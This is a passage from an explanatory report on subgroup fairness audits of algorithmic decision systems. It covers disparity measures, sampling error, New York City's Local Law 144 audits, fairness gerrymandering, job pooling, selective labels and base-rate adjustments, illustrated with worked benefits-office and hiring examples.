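# Finding the subgroups an algorithmic decision system harms: adaptive and representation-based search in fairness audits

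## What a subgroup audit measures

A fairness audit checks how a decision system treats different groups of people. A decision system is any rule or model whose output sorts people, for example into job applicants to interview or reject, or benefit claimants to pay or investigate. The auditor takes a record of past decisions, computes a measure of bad treatment for each group, and checks whether any group fares worse than it should. Most audits compare a few groups that the auditor named beforehand, such as men and women. A subgroup audit also compares smaller and less obvious groups, often using a computer program to find them in the data.

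Some decision systems are very simple. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants scored students for checks using their type of education, age and distance to their parents' address. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) later examined that rule in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. Other systems learn from past cases. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model that sorts requests for an advance on Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, into high risk of fraud or not. The high-risk requests then go to an employee, mixed with a control group, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of the system. In an October 2026 answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department maintains that no AI model refers claims directly for fraud investigation. The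 invented office in the example below uses a blunter process.

### A table of decisions and outcomes

Suppose a benefits office runs a model that gives every claim a risk score and flags high-scoring claims for investigation, which delays payment. An auditor obtains the records of 10,000 claims that the developers did not use to build the model. Each record holds the claimant's characteristics, the score, the decision and the truth about the claim, which the office later established by checking all 10,000 by hand. Such records are audit data, which Cherian and Candès (2023) call an "audit trail" in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*. Their methods need only these records, so the auditor never has to look inside the model. Real offices seldom know the truth about every claim, since they mostly learn it for claims that somebody investigated.

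The table gives the counts for everyone and for one group, part-time workers under 25.

| | Incorrect claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claimants, flagged | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| All claimants, not flagged | 400 | 8,100 | 8,500 |
| Part-time workers under 25, flagged | 30 | 32 | 62 |
| Part-time workers under 25, not flagged | 20 | 168 | 188 |

The selection rate is the share of people the system picks out. Here it is 1,500 of 10,000, or 15%. It does not account for whether the claims were correct.

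The false positive rate is the share of people with correct claims whom the model flags, here 900 of 9,000, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of incorrect claims that the model does not flag, here 400 of 1,000, or 40%. If $D=1$ stands for a flag and $Y=1$ for an incorrect claim, the overall flag rate is $P(D=1)$, the false positive rate is $P(D=1 \mid Y=0)$, and the false negative rate is $P(D=0 \mid Y=1)$.

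The error that harms a person depends on which outcome is called positive. In this office a positive is a flag, so a false positive harms the claimant. In hiring, a positive usually means an offer, so the harmful error is a false negative, which rejects a good candidate. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes this reversal as a frequent source of confusion. Readers of an audit therefore need to know which outcome the auditor coded as 1.

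Calibration concerns the score behind the decision. A score is calibrated if, among all people who receive a given value, the outcome occurs at that rate. Suppose the model issues only two scores, 40% for each claim it flags and 5% for each of the others. Of the 1,500 flagged claims, 600 (40%) were incorrect, as were 400 (4.7%) of the 8,500 others. The score is therefore close to calibrated for claimants as a whole, but it can still be wrong for some of them. Among part-time workers under 25, 30 of the 62 flagged claims (48%) were incorrect, so the model's 40% understates the risk in this group.

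### Disparity

An audit needs one number for how far a group's treatment departs from what the auditor expected. Cherian and Candès supply a definition general enough for nearly every measure in use. Give each person a value $L$, average it over the group $G$, and subtract a target $\theta$:

$$\epsilon(G) = \mathbb{E}[L \mid G] - \theta$$

The result $\epsilon(G)$ is the group's disparity. For the false positive rate, $G$ contains only the honest members of the group, $L$ is 1 for each person the model flagged and 0 for everyone else, and the target is the rate among all honest claimants. The mean of $L$ is the group's false positive rate, 32 of 200 or 16%, and subtracting the target of 10% gives a disparity of 6 percentage points. The selection rate works the same way but counts all claimants, not only honest ones. For calibration, $L$ is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the score, and the target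 is zero.

| Measure | All claimants | Part-time workers under 25 | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 15% | 24.8% (62 of 250) | +9.8 points |
| False positive rate | 10% | 16% (32 of 200) | +6 points |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% (20 of 50) | 0 |
| Share incorrect among claims scored 40% | 40% | 48.4% (30 of 62) | +8.4 points |

The system wrongly flags honest people in this group more often than other honest claimants, yet the score is too low for the group as a whole. Both can be true because incorrect claims are twice as common in this group, at 20% (50 of 250) compared with 10% overall. The auditor has to choose which row should count as harm and defend that choice, which a later section discusses.

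These comparisons have names in the literature. *Fairmetrics* (2025), which describes a package for the statistical language R, defines statistical parity as equal selection rates, equal opportunity as equal false negative rates, and predictive equality as equal false positive rates.

Audits also differ in what they compare a group's rate with. Some subtract the rate for the whole population, as above. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares each group with everyone outside it, and notes that for a small group the two methods give nearly the same result. In the example, the model flagged 868 of the 8,800 honest claimants outside the group, or 9.9%, so this method gives a disparity of 6.1 points instead of 6.0.

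### Groups, protected attributes and proxies

A subgroup is any set of people defined by a rule on their recorded characteristics, such as "part-time and under 25." This report calls the group a segment if a program found it by searching the records, and simply a subgroup if the auditor wrote down the rule before opening the data. Even for the same people, the evidence against the system is weaker when the data suggested the group.

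A protected attribute is a characteristic for which the law restricts unequal treatment. Holstege and colleagues list the main ones in European law as race and ethnicity, sex and gender, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation, nationality, and marital or family status. The example group is defined by age, which is a protected attribute, and working hours, which are not on that list.

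Auditors often have to work without these attributes. The European Union's data protection regulation restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not on age or gender. People also withhold such information. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, mention job applicants who, fearing discrimination, leave out their gender when the other gender dominates the field.

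Removing a protected attribute from the data does not remove its influence, because other columns, called proxies, carry some of the same information. Working hours, for example, can be a proxy for gender. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a pension rule distinguishing part-time from full-time workers was indirect discrimination because, as Holstege and colleagues recount, women made up more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain in 2012. Stanford MSE 125's online course text, *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, uses the example of the American postcode, which can correlate with race. Several weak proxies can also reveal an attribute when combined. *Classification* describes a website that women were only slightly more likely to visit. A visit to it is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many such clues, which together allow a fairly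 accurate guess.

Auditors may also use a proxy in place of an attribute they cannot obtain. Wang and colleagues warn that a proxy with a weak or mistaken link to the real attribute can make a system look fairer or less fair than it is.

### Representations

Some methods in later sections group people by overall similarity instead of by a rule on one or two columns. They represent each person as a list of numbers and measure the distance between lists.

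In the simplest case, an auditor can measure how similar people are directly from the recorded columns. Three claimants might be recorded by age and weekly hours as (23, 16), (24, 18) and (58, 38). The straight-line distance between the first two is about 2, and between the first and the third about 41, so the first two belong together. Holstege and colleagues compare students' records this way, but where the columns hold categories instead of quantities, they count the columns on which two students differ. Distances also depend on the units. If the auditor adds annual income in euros as a third column, differences in income will far outweigh those in age and hours unless the auditor rescales the columns.

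A claimant's letter has no such columns. A language model can convert the letter into a representation, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Training tends to give texts with similar meanings similar representations. "My shifts change every week" and "the agency rings me when there is work" share no words, but a good model would represent them similarly. An auditor could use these representations to discover that the office wrongly flags people with irregular work, even though no column records irregular work. The individual numbers usually have no plain meaning, so someone must read the letters to find out what the group has in common.

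### Sampling error

The 200 honest part-time workers under 25 are a sample. Other people of the same kind claimed in other months, and more will claim next year. Even if the model's false positive rate for all of them were exactly 10%, a batch of 200 would often contain 15 flagged people, or 26, instead of 20. This chance difference between a batch and the population behind it is sampling error. Its typical size, the standard error, depends on the rate $p$ and the number of people $n$:

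$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.84}{200}} \approx 0.026$$

The group's estimated rate is 16%, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of this estimate, from 10.9% to 21.1%. The 95% means that if auditors drew many batches and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

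A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the group and all other honest claimants had the same true rate. The gap here is 6.1 points, which is 2.9 times its standard error of 2.1 points under that assumption. Chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about four times in a thousand, so the p-value is 0.004. Researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below a level they set in advance, commonly 0.05. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the same test to compare each group of patients with all the others. It calculates confidence intervals with Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small groups and would give 11.6% to 21.7% here.

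People often misread both numbers. The calculation behind a p-value of 0.004 assumes equal treatment, so the result does not mean there is a 0.4% probability that the system is fair. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such errors in every kind of participant group, including people who teach research methods. Reporting an effect size with its interval reduced some mistakes, but error rates stayed high.

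Group size strongly affects what an audit can detect. If the same 16% rate came from only 50 honest claimants, the simple interval would run from about 6% to 26%, which is compatible with both no disparity and a rate more than twice the average. Ferrara and colleagues calculated the smallest group in which their test can detect a disadvantage. If the system refuses 90% of people overall, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends that auditors treat a group below such a limit as unresolved rather than cleared.

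In very large samples, by contrast, a gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter. With half a million honest claimants in each of two groups, a gap of 0.2 percentage points around a rate of 10% has a p-value below 0.001, but few people would call it harm. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP's February 2024 analysis of its advances model found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. Statistical significance alone does not show how large those disparities were.

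### The order of the work

The auditor first decides what counts as harm and how large a gap is worth acting on. For the benefits office, the harm might be a wrongful flag, which is measured by the false positive rate. In their audit of COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, Cherian and Candès looked for groups whose false positive rate exceeded the average by more than 5 percentage points. By that standard, the young part-time workers are a doubtful case. Their disparity is 6 points, with an interval from roughly 1 to 11, which is good evidence of some gap but poor evidence of one above 5.

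Next, the auditor or a program searches the possible subgroups for those with the largest disparities. The auditor then tests those subgroups on records that the search did not use, because a program that tries a thousand groups will find a few gaps like this one by chance. Holstege and colleagues therefore split their data, using one part to form groups of students and the other to test them.

Someone must still judge whether a disparity that survives the test is a wrong. Holstege and colleagues leave that judgement to human experts, with the statistics as a starting point. In its *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025), DWP says that at this stage it considers the measured disparities, the scale of the fraud, the safeguards around the model and the model's effect on claimants, including how quickly they receive their money. The department found that when the model marked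 a request as high risk and an employee then approved it, the median payment arrived one day later than for requests approved automatically.

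## How a fixed list of groups misses harm

An auditor who chooses the groups before looking at the data works from a fixed grid, which is a list of categories. These are usually protected categories, such as sex and ethnicity, and sometimes combinations of these, such as Black women. Even with correct calculations, the auditor can clear a system that treats some people badly. Opposite errors can cancel out within a group, and combining results from different jobs can hide differences between them. A category can also be too broad, or the harm can follow a characteristic that is not on the list.

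### The grid in New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or assess staff for promotion. An independent auditor must examine the software every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results.

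The auditor's calculations follow *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* of the Rules of the City of New York, which the city adopted in April 2023 and had not amended by November 2025. The auditor computes a selection rate for each sex, for each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 groups that come from crossing the two lists. Dividing a group's rate by the rate of the most selected group gives its impact ratio. These are four of the 14 crossed groups in the city's own worked example:

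| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and readers usually judge these ratios by the four-fifths rule. Under guidelines that US federal agencies have used since 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. As *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

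In the example, only the Native American or Alaska Native women have an impact ratio below 0.8, and there are 17 of them. If the software had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. The rule also lets an auditor omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, if the summary gives the reason, the number of applicants and the selection rate. Three of the 14 groups in the example are that small, including these women.

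Employers who break the law risk fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the city has enforced it weakly. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote in 2025. The agency has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research division for data-heavy investigations. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

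### Opposite errors that cancel

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes an extreme case. Suppose a population consists of 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 White men and 100 White women. A classifier, a model that sorts cases into yes or no, accepts all the Black men, all the White women and nobody else.

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
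| Black | 100% (100 of 100) | 0% (0 of 100) | 50% (100 of 200) |
| White | 0% (0 of 100) | 100% (100 of 100) | 50% (100 of 200) |
| Black and White together | 50% (100 of 200) | 50% (100 of 200) | 50% (200 of 400) |

An auditor who compares men with women finds a 50% acceptance rate in both groups, and so does one who compares Black people with White people. The rate for women is the average of 0% for Black women and 100% for White women, so it doesn't reveal that the classifier rejects every Black woman. Averaging can hide differences in error rates too. If half the people in each combination of race and gender are qualified, the classifier rejects half of the qualified women and half of the qualified men, but it rejects every qualified Black woman.

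Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. Real models are unlikely to be so extreme, but the researchers found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data.

New York's grid would reveal this pattern because it crosses sex with race, but it would not reveal a similar pattern that also depends on age. Suppose the classifier accepts Black men and White women if they are under 40, and Black women and White men if they are 40 or over. If half the people in each crossing of race and sex are under 40, the acceptance rate is 50% in all four crossings, but 0% or 100% once each is divided by age. A pattern like this can stay hidden however many attributes the auditor crosses, because it can depend on one more.

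Published audits show that single categories miss some disparities. Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 Local Law 144 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. Some probably reflect chance in very small groups, as with the 17 women above, so the 53% figure does not measure how common cancellation is.

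### Adding different jobs together

Averages over several jobs can hide harm too. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose the tool recommends 70% of Black applicants for the warehouse job and 30% for the finance job, but 50% of White applicants for each. If each group splits its applications evenly between the two jobs, the overall recommendation rate is 50% for both groups.

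*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of masking in real decisions. The data come from pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. For each client, pymetrics trains a model on the game play of at least 50 employees already in the role. The model then marks every applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend", and employers are unlikely to consider applicants it does not recommend. The data cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

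Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio of about 0.90 passes the four-fifths rule, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier found no problem in pooled figures either. Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, because the federal guidelines apply to individual jobs. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) showed adverse impact.

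With so many tests, some of the 136 would meet both conditions by chance. After a standard correction for multiple testing, about 82 positions remained, or 10.6% of all positions. They received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, 25.9% of all that this group submitted. If the software had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as it recommended the most recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

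Pooling similar jobs hid much of the adverse impact. In computer and mathematical occupations, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 15 of the 48 individual positions (31%) showed adverse impact before correction, and about 17% did after it.

The main weakness of the study is that 59.8% of applicants have no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low because they could not count affected applicants who did not state their race, and they had to leave out positions where too few applicants stated it. The rates could be too high or too low if people who gave their race fared differently from those who did not. The researchers also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job. Their results can justify an investigation, but they do not establish that any employer broke the law.

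Pooling jobs can also create a gap that isn't present in any single job. Suppose one job accepts 60% of applicants of every race and another accepts 20%. If 80% of White applicants apply to the first job and 80% of Black applicants apply to the second, the pooled acceptance rates are 52% and 28%. The ratio is 0.54, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, even though neither job treats the groups differently.

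New York's rule lets auditors pool data from several employers. In its worked example, a software vendor supplies the data, and the auditor calculates one set of rates from all of it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately instead. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its published audit contained. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses.

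### Bands that are too wide

Age is a number, so an auditor who wants to compare age groups has to cut it into bands. The position of the cut can determine the result. Suppose the 9,000 honest claimants at the benefits office from the previous section divide by age like this:

| Age | Honest claimants | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 21 | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| 22 to 39 | 3,600 | 300 | 8.3% |
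| All under 40 | 4,000 | 400 | 10% |
| 40 and over | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |

An audit that splits claimants only at age 40 finds that the model wrongly flags 10% of each group, even though it wrongly flags a quarter of those under 22. Claimants under 22 make up only a tenth of the under-40 group, and the slightly lower rate among people aged 22 to 39 offsets their higher rate.

The harm would be hard to see even without that offset. If the model flagged 10% of those aged 22 to 39, the rate for the whole under-40 band would be 11.5%. The 15-point gap for the youngest would shrink to 1.5 points across the band, because they make up only a tenth of it.

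Moving the cut to 22 would expose this harm, but an auditor would have to suspect it first. A cut can also split an affected group. If a model treats people aged 35 to 44 badly, a boundary at 40 puts half of them on each side, and both bands may look equally bad. Narrower bands reduce these risks but leave fewer people in each.

Racial categories, like bands, can hide differences within them. New York's grid has one category for all Asian applicants, so better treatment of people of Indian descent could hide poor treatment of people of Filipino descent. The pymetrics categories followed US government definitions, although many applicants lived outside the US and the most common city in the data was London. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the options may not have suited everyone who had to choose one.

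### Characteristics nobody listed

New York's grid leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, all long-standing grounds for discrimination at work. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes these omissions partly to industry lobbying. They also found that almost every auditor reported only the required categories.

If an unlisted characteristic is equally common in every listed group, comparing those groups won't reveal harm to the people who have it. Suppose a hiring test rejects everyone who uses a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud for blind people, and selects half of everyone else. If 2% of men and 2% of women use one, the selection rate is 49% for both sexes and the impact ratio is 1.

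Comparing groups does reveal some of the harm if the characteristic is more common in one group. Suppose the software instead rejects everyone with a two-year gap in employment, which 10% of women and 2% of men have, and again selects half of the rest. The selection rates are then 45% for women and 49% for men. Their ratio of 0.92 passes the four-fifths rule, even though the software rejects everyone with such a gap.

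In other cases, such as irregular work in the benefits office example, nobody recorded the characteristic, so no grid built from the data's columns can include it.

Missing answers cause a related problem for characteristics that are on the list. Local Law 144 audits leave out people whose sex or race is unknown and state how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several the people left out far outnumbered those included. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rate that each group could have. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the software selected $s$, and $x$ applicants are unknown, then

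$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the unknown applicants belong to it and the software rejected them. The upper limit is the rate if the software selected them all instead. In the city's example, the software selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and 250 people have an unknown sex or race. The true rate for Black applicants could therefore be anywhere from 26.6% to 65.6%, and their impact ratio, reported as 0.84, could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

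If the missing people all came from one group, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is unlikely, 70% of the impact ratios they examined could be below 0.8. The share falls to 28% if the missing people are divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else.

### Crossing every category

An auditor might respond by listing every recorded characteristic, cutting each one finely and crossing them all. The number of groups then grows very quickly. Five attributes with 2, 5, 4, 10 and 8 values produce

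$$2 \times 5 \times 4 \times 10 \times 8 = 3{,}200$$

cells. A sample of 100,000 people, which is large for an audit, leaves an average of about 31 in each. That is below the minimum group size of 35 in the example from Ferrara and colleagues.

In cells this small, most of the differences in error rates are due to chance. If a model wrongly flags 10% of honest people everywhere, and each cell holds 31 of them, cells will average about three flags. But roughly 270 of the 3,200 cells will contain six or more, a rate of at least 19%, even though the system treats everyone equally. A cell where the model really does flag 20% of honest people would also average about six flags, so the auditor could not distinguish it from the others.

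The problem is worse in real populations because people are spread unevenly across the cells. A few common combinations contain thousands of people, while many others contain two or three, or none.

Full crossing also breaks up groups that were large enough to test. Suppose the harm falls on people with one value of the ten-valued attribute and one value of the eight-valued attribute. If people are spread evenly, this group has 1,250 members, enough to estimate a 10% rate with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. The full grid splits them into 40 cells of about 31 people, where the standard error is 5.4 points.

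It makes more sense to test groups defined by any number of attributes, from one to all five, but this creates even more groups. Each attribute can take one of its values or be left open, which gives $3 \times 6 \times 5 \times 11 \times 9 = 8{,}910$ combinations, including the one that leaves all five open and covers the whole sample. Many of these groups are large enough to measure, but nobody could examine them all by hand, and some will appear to be harmed just by chance.

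### What speaks for a fixed grid

When auditors use the same short list of groups, others can compare their results across employers and years. Gerchick and colleagues could combine the work of 11 auditors into one data set because most of it followed the same grid. Even so, 54% of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the comparison is with the most selected group. Auditors had interpreted the rule differently when deciding which groups could serve as the comparison. Audits that each searched for their own groups would be much harder to compare.

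Fixed categories also match the groups that the law protects, so a finding has an obvious legal meaning. The city's consumer and worker protection department, DCWP (2023), took the categories for Local Law 144 from the EEO-1, a form on which larger American employers report the sex and race of their staff to the EEOC. This tie to federal practice is weakening:

- In June 2026, as Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reported, the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on unintentional discrimination violate the Constitution.
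- In July the commission voted to publish a proposal to end the workforce reports, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, urged the public to defend the EEO-1.
- By October a proposal to withdraw decades-old federal guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

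Local Law 144 is a city law and does not depend on these federal decisions, but its categories may soon refer to a form that employers no longer file.

Publishing a fixed list of groups before an audit also makes the audit harder to manipulate, because the auditor can't choose groups to suit the results. Kearns and colleagues note that anyone allowed to define a group after seeing the results could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it got wrong. A company could instead look for groups that make every gap disappear.

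Other choices are still open. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model that gives the most favourable figures. Local Law 144 allows test data when an employer has too few real records, and some auditors used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Those audits included the required categories, but their results may have been unrelated to how the software treated real applicants.

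## Choosing the harm measure and the groups to search

A search program returns the subgroup that does worst on one measure, out of all the subgroups it is allowed to consider, called the search class. Before running it, the auditor has to choose the measure, the attributes, the comparison group, the smallest subgroup worth testing and the search class. Each of these choices can change which subgroup comes out worst.

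### One segment under four measures

Suppose the benefits office records who cares for a disabled relative, and a search returns the 1,000 carers as a segment. Only 20 of their claims are incorrect. The model flags 10 of those 20, along with 120 of the 980 correct ones.

| Measure | All claimants | Carers | Carers appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 15% | 13% (130 of 1,000) | favoured |
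| False positive rate | 10% | 12.2% (120 of 980) | harmed |
| Share of decisions that were wrong | 13% | 13% (130 of 1,000) | equally treated |
| Share of flags that hit a correct claim | 60% | 92.3% (120 of 130) | harmed |

The model flags carers less often than other people, but there is much less reason to flag them. An auditor who searched for high selection rates would miss this segment.

An auditor can compute selection rates from the decisions alone. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks use them. But selection rates don't reflect need or merit. If a hospital offers a scan to equal shares of two groups, and illness is twice as common in one group, a larger share of that group's sick members go without.

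### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Error rates do take need or merit into account, but they require the true outcomes, and the decision often determines whose outcomes are known. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would commit an offence while awaiting trial only if it releases that defendant.

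Suppose the benefits office checks only the claims that the model flags. Every claimant it knows to be honest was then flagged, so the recorded false positive rate is 100% in every group and the disparity between groups is always zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves the equivalent result for lending. Among accepted applicants, the gap between groups in true positive rates (the share of good borrowers accepted) is always zero, however many good borrowers the lender turned away.

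One remedy is to predict the missing outcomes, but prediction errors can create a gap between groups. Suppose a lender rejects 60% of one group and 20% of another, and the predictions overstate repayment by 5 percentage points among rejected people in both. By Valdrighi and colleagues' formula, the lender's measured accuracy falls by $0.6 \times 5 = 3$ points in the first group and $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ point in the second. The audit would then report a 2-point gap even though the lender was equally accurate for both groups.

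Another remedy is to reweight the known outcomes so that they represent everyone. Liu and colleagues show that this works if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with known outcomes are no different from the rest. This condition fails if, for example, judges release defendants because of something they saw in court and did not write down.

Random checks avoid the assumption. If the office also investigated a random 5% of its 8,500 unflagged claims, each of those 425 claims would represent 20 unflagged claims. This would give a usable estimate for claimants as a whole. But only 188 of the unflagged claims came from part-time workers under 25, so the checks would include about nine of them. Estimating error rates for small segments therefore takes far more random checks than estimating a single overall rate.

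### Inaccuracy and harm

Some search methods look for groups with high average loss, which is the mean size of the model's errors in either direction. This finds people for whom the model is inaccurate, but they may not be the people it harms. For example, when a model error causes the office to miss an incorrect claim, the claimant still gets paid.

Average loss is also higher for people whose outcomes are hard to predict. If everyone in a group has the same true risk $p$ and receives $p$ as their score, the average squared error is still $p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 for people with a 50% risk and about 0.05 for people with a 5% risk. A search for high average loss would return the 50% group even though that group's scores are exactly right.

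Conversely, an accurate model can do harm. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future health costs, but less had been spent on Black patients than on White patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who treated cost as the true outcome could have found nothing wrong, so choosing a harm measure includes choosing the outcome column.

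### Adjusting for base rates

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, such as the share of claims that are incorrect. When base rates differ, some gaps are unavoidable. Chouldechova proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that if flags are right equally often in two groups with different base rates, the groups must differ in their false positive or false negative rates. For a base rate $p$, a share $v$ of flags that are right, and a false negative rate $FNR$,

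$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

For all claimants, $p$ is 10%, $v$ is 40% and the false negative rate is 40%, so the false positive rate is 10%. If $p$ rises to 20% and the other two stay the same, the false positive rate must rise to 22.5%.

Corbett-Davies and Goel explain in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that a group's higher false positive rate may mean that the system applies a lower threshold to the group, which is discrimination, or only that the group has a higher base rate.

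Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, found that the choice of measure reversed the result for age in COMPAS's reoffending scores. When they searched for raised false positive rates, the worst-treated group was defendants under 25 arrested on felony charges. When they searched for people who reoffended less than others with similar scores, the worst-treated group was men aged 25 or over with at most five earlier offences.

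Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, propose a criterion that lets a difference in base rates excuse part of an error-rate gap, but not all of it. A segment $S$ passes if

$$FPR(S) - FPR(\sim S) \;\le\; \lambda\,[\,p(S) - p(\sim S)\,]$$

Here $\sim S$ is everyone outside the segment, and $p(S)$ is the average estimated risk of the segment's members who did not have the outcome. The auditor chooses $\lambda$. If the segment's risk is no higher than other people's, the criterion allows no gap against it.

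Their example has two groups of defendants, the first with a 51% chance of reoffending and the second with 49%. A threshold of 50% labels everyone in the first group high-risk and nobody in the second, so the false positive rates are 100% and 0%. An audit that accepts any gap accompanied by a difference in risk would allow this. The new criterion rejects it for every $\lambda$ below 50, because the 100-point gap is 50 times the 2-point difference in risk. With $\lambda = 0$, the criterion requires equal false positive rates.

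Part-time workers under 25 at the benefits office have a false positive rate 6.1 percentage points above everyone else's. If each person has the average risk of their group, the difference in risk is 10.3 points (20% versus 9.7%). The gap is then insufficiently justified if $\lambda$ is below about 0.6, and justified otherwise.

The result depends heavily on $\lambda$, which Menghani and colleagues define as the cost of a false positive plus the cost of a false negative, divided by the cost of a gap between groups. To estimate that last cost, they suggest asking a policymaker to compare two systems. For example, one system might wrongly flag 30% of group A and 10% of group B, while the other wrongly flags both groups at the same rate. The policymaker would then say how high that shared rate could go before they preferred the unequal system.

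If both kinds of error are weighted equally, an answer of 25% gives $\lambda = 2$ and an answer of 30% gives $\lambda = 1$. To reach $\lambda = 0.6$, the policymaker would have to answer about 37%, accepting a system that is worse for both groups to make them equal. A policymaker unwilling to accept that would have to call the gap for young part-time workers justified.

On COMPAS data, the segments that the search returned depended on $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, it first returned defendants with more than five earlier offences, who reoffend often. With $\lambda = 1$, after a correction for the first segment found, it returned women under 25 facing felony charges, who reoffend at a rate closer to the average. With $\lambda$ at 3 or above, it returned no segments.

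The criterion also depends on recorded outcomes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's recorded base rate is too high and the formula permits too much harm to that group. Menghani and colleagues also ask who should set $\lambda$, and suggest that auditors could report results for many values and let readers judge.

### The decision behind the score

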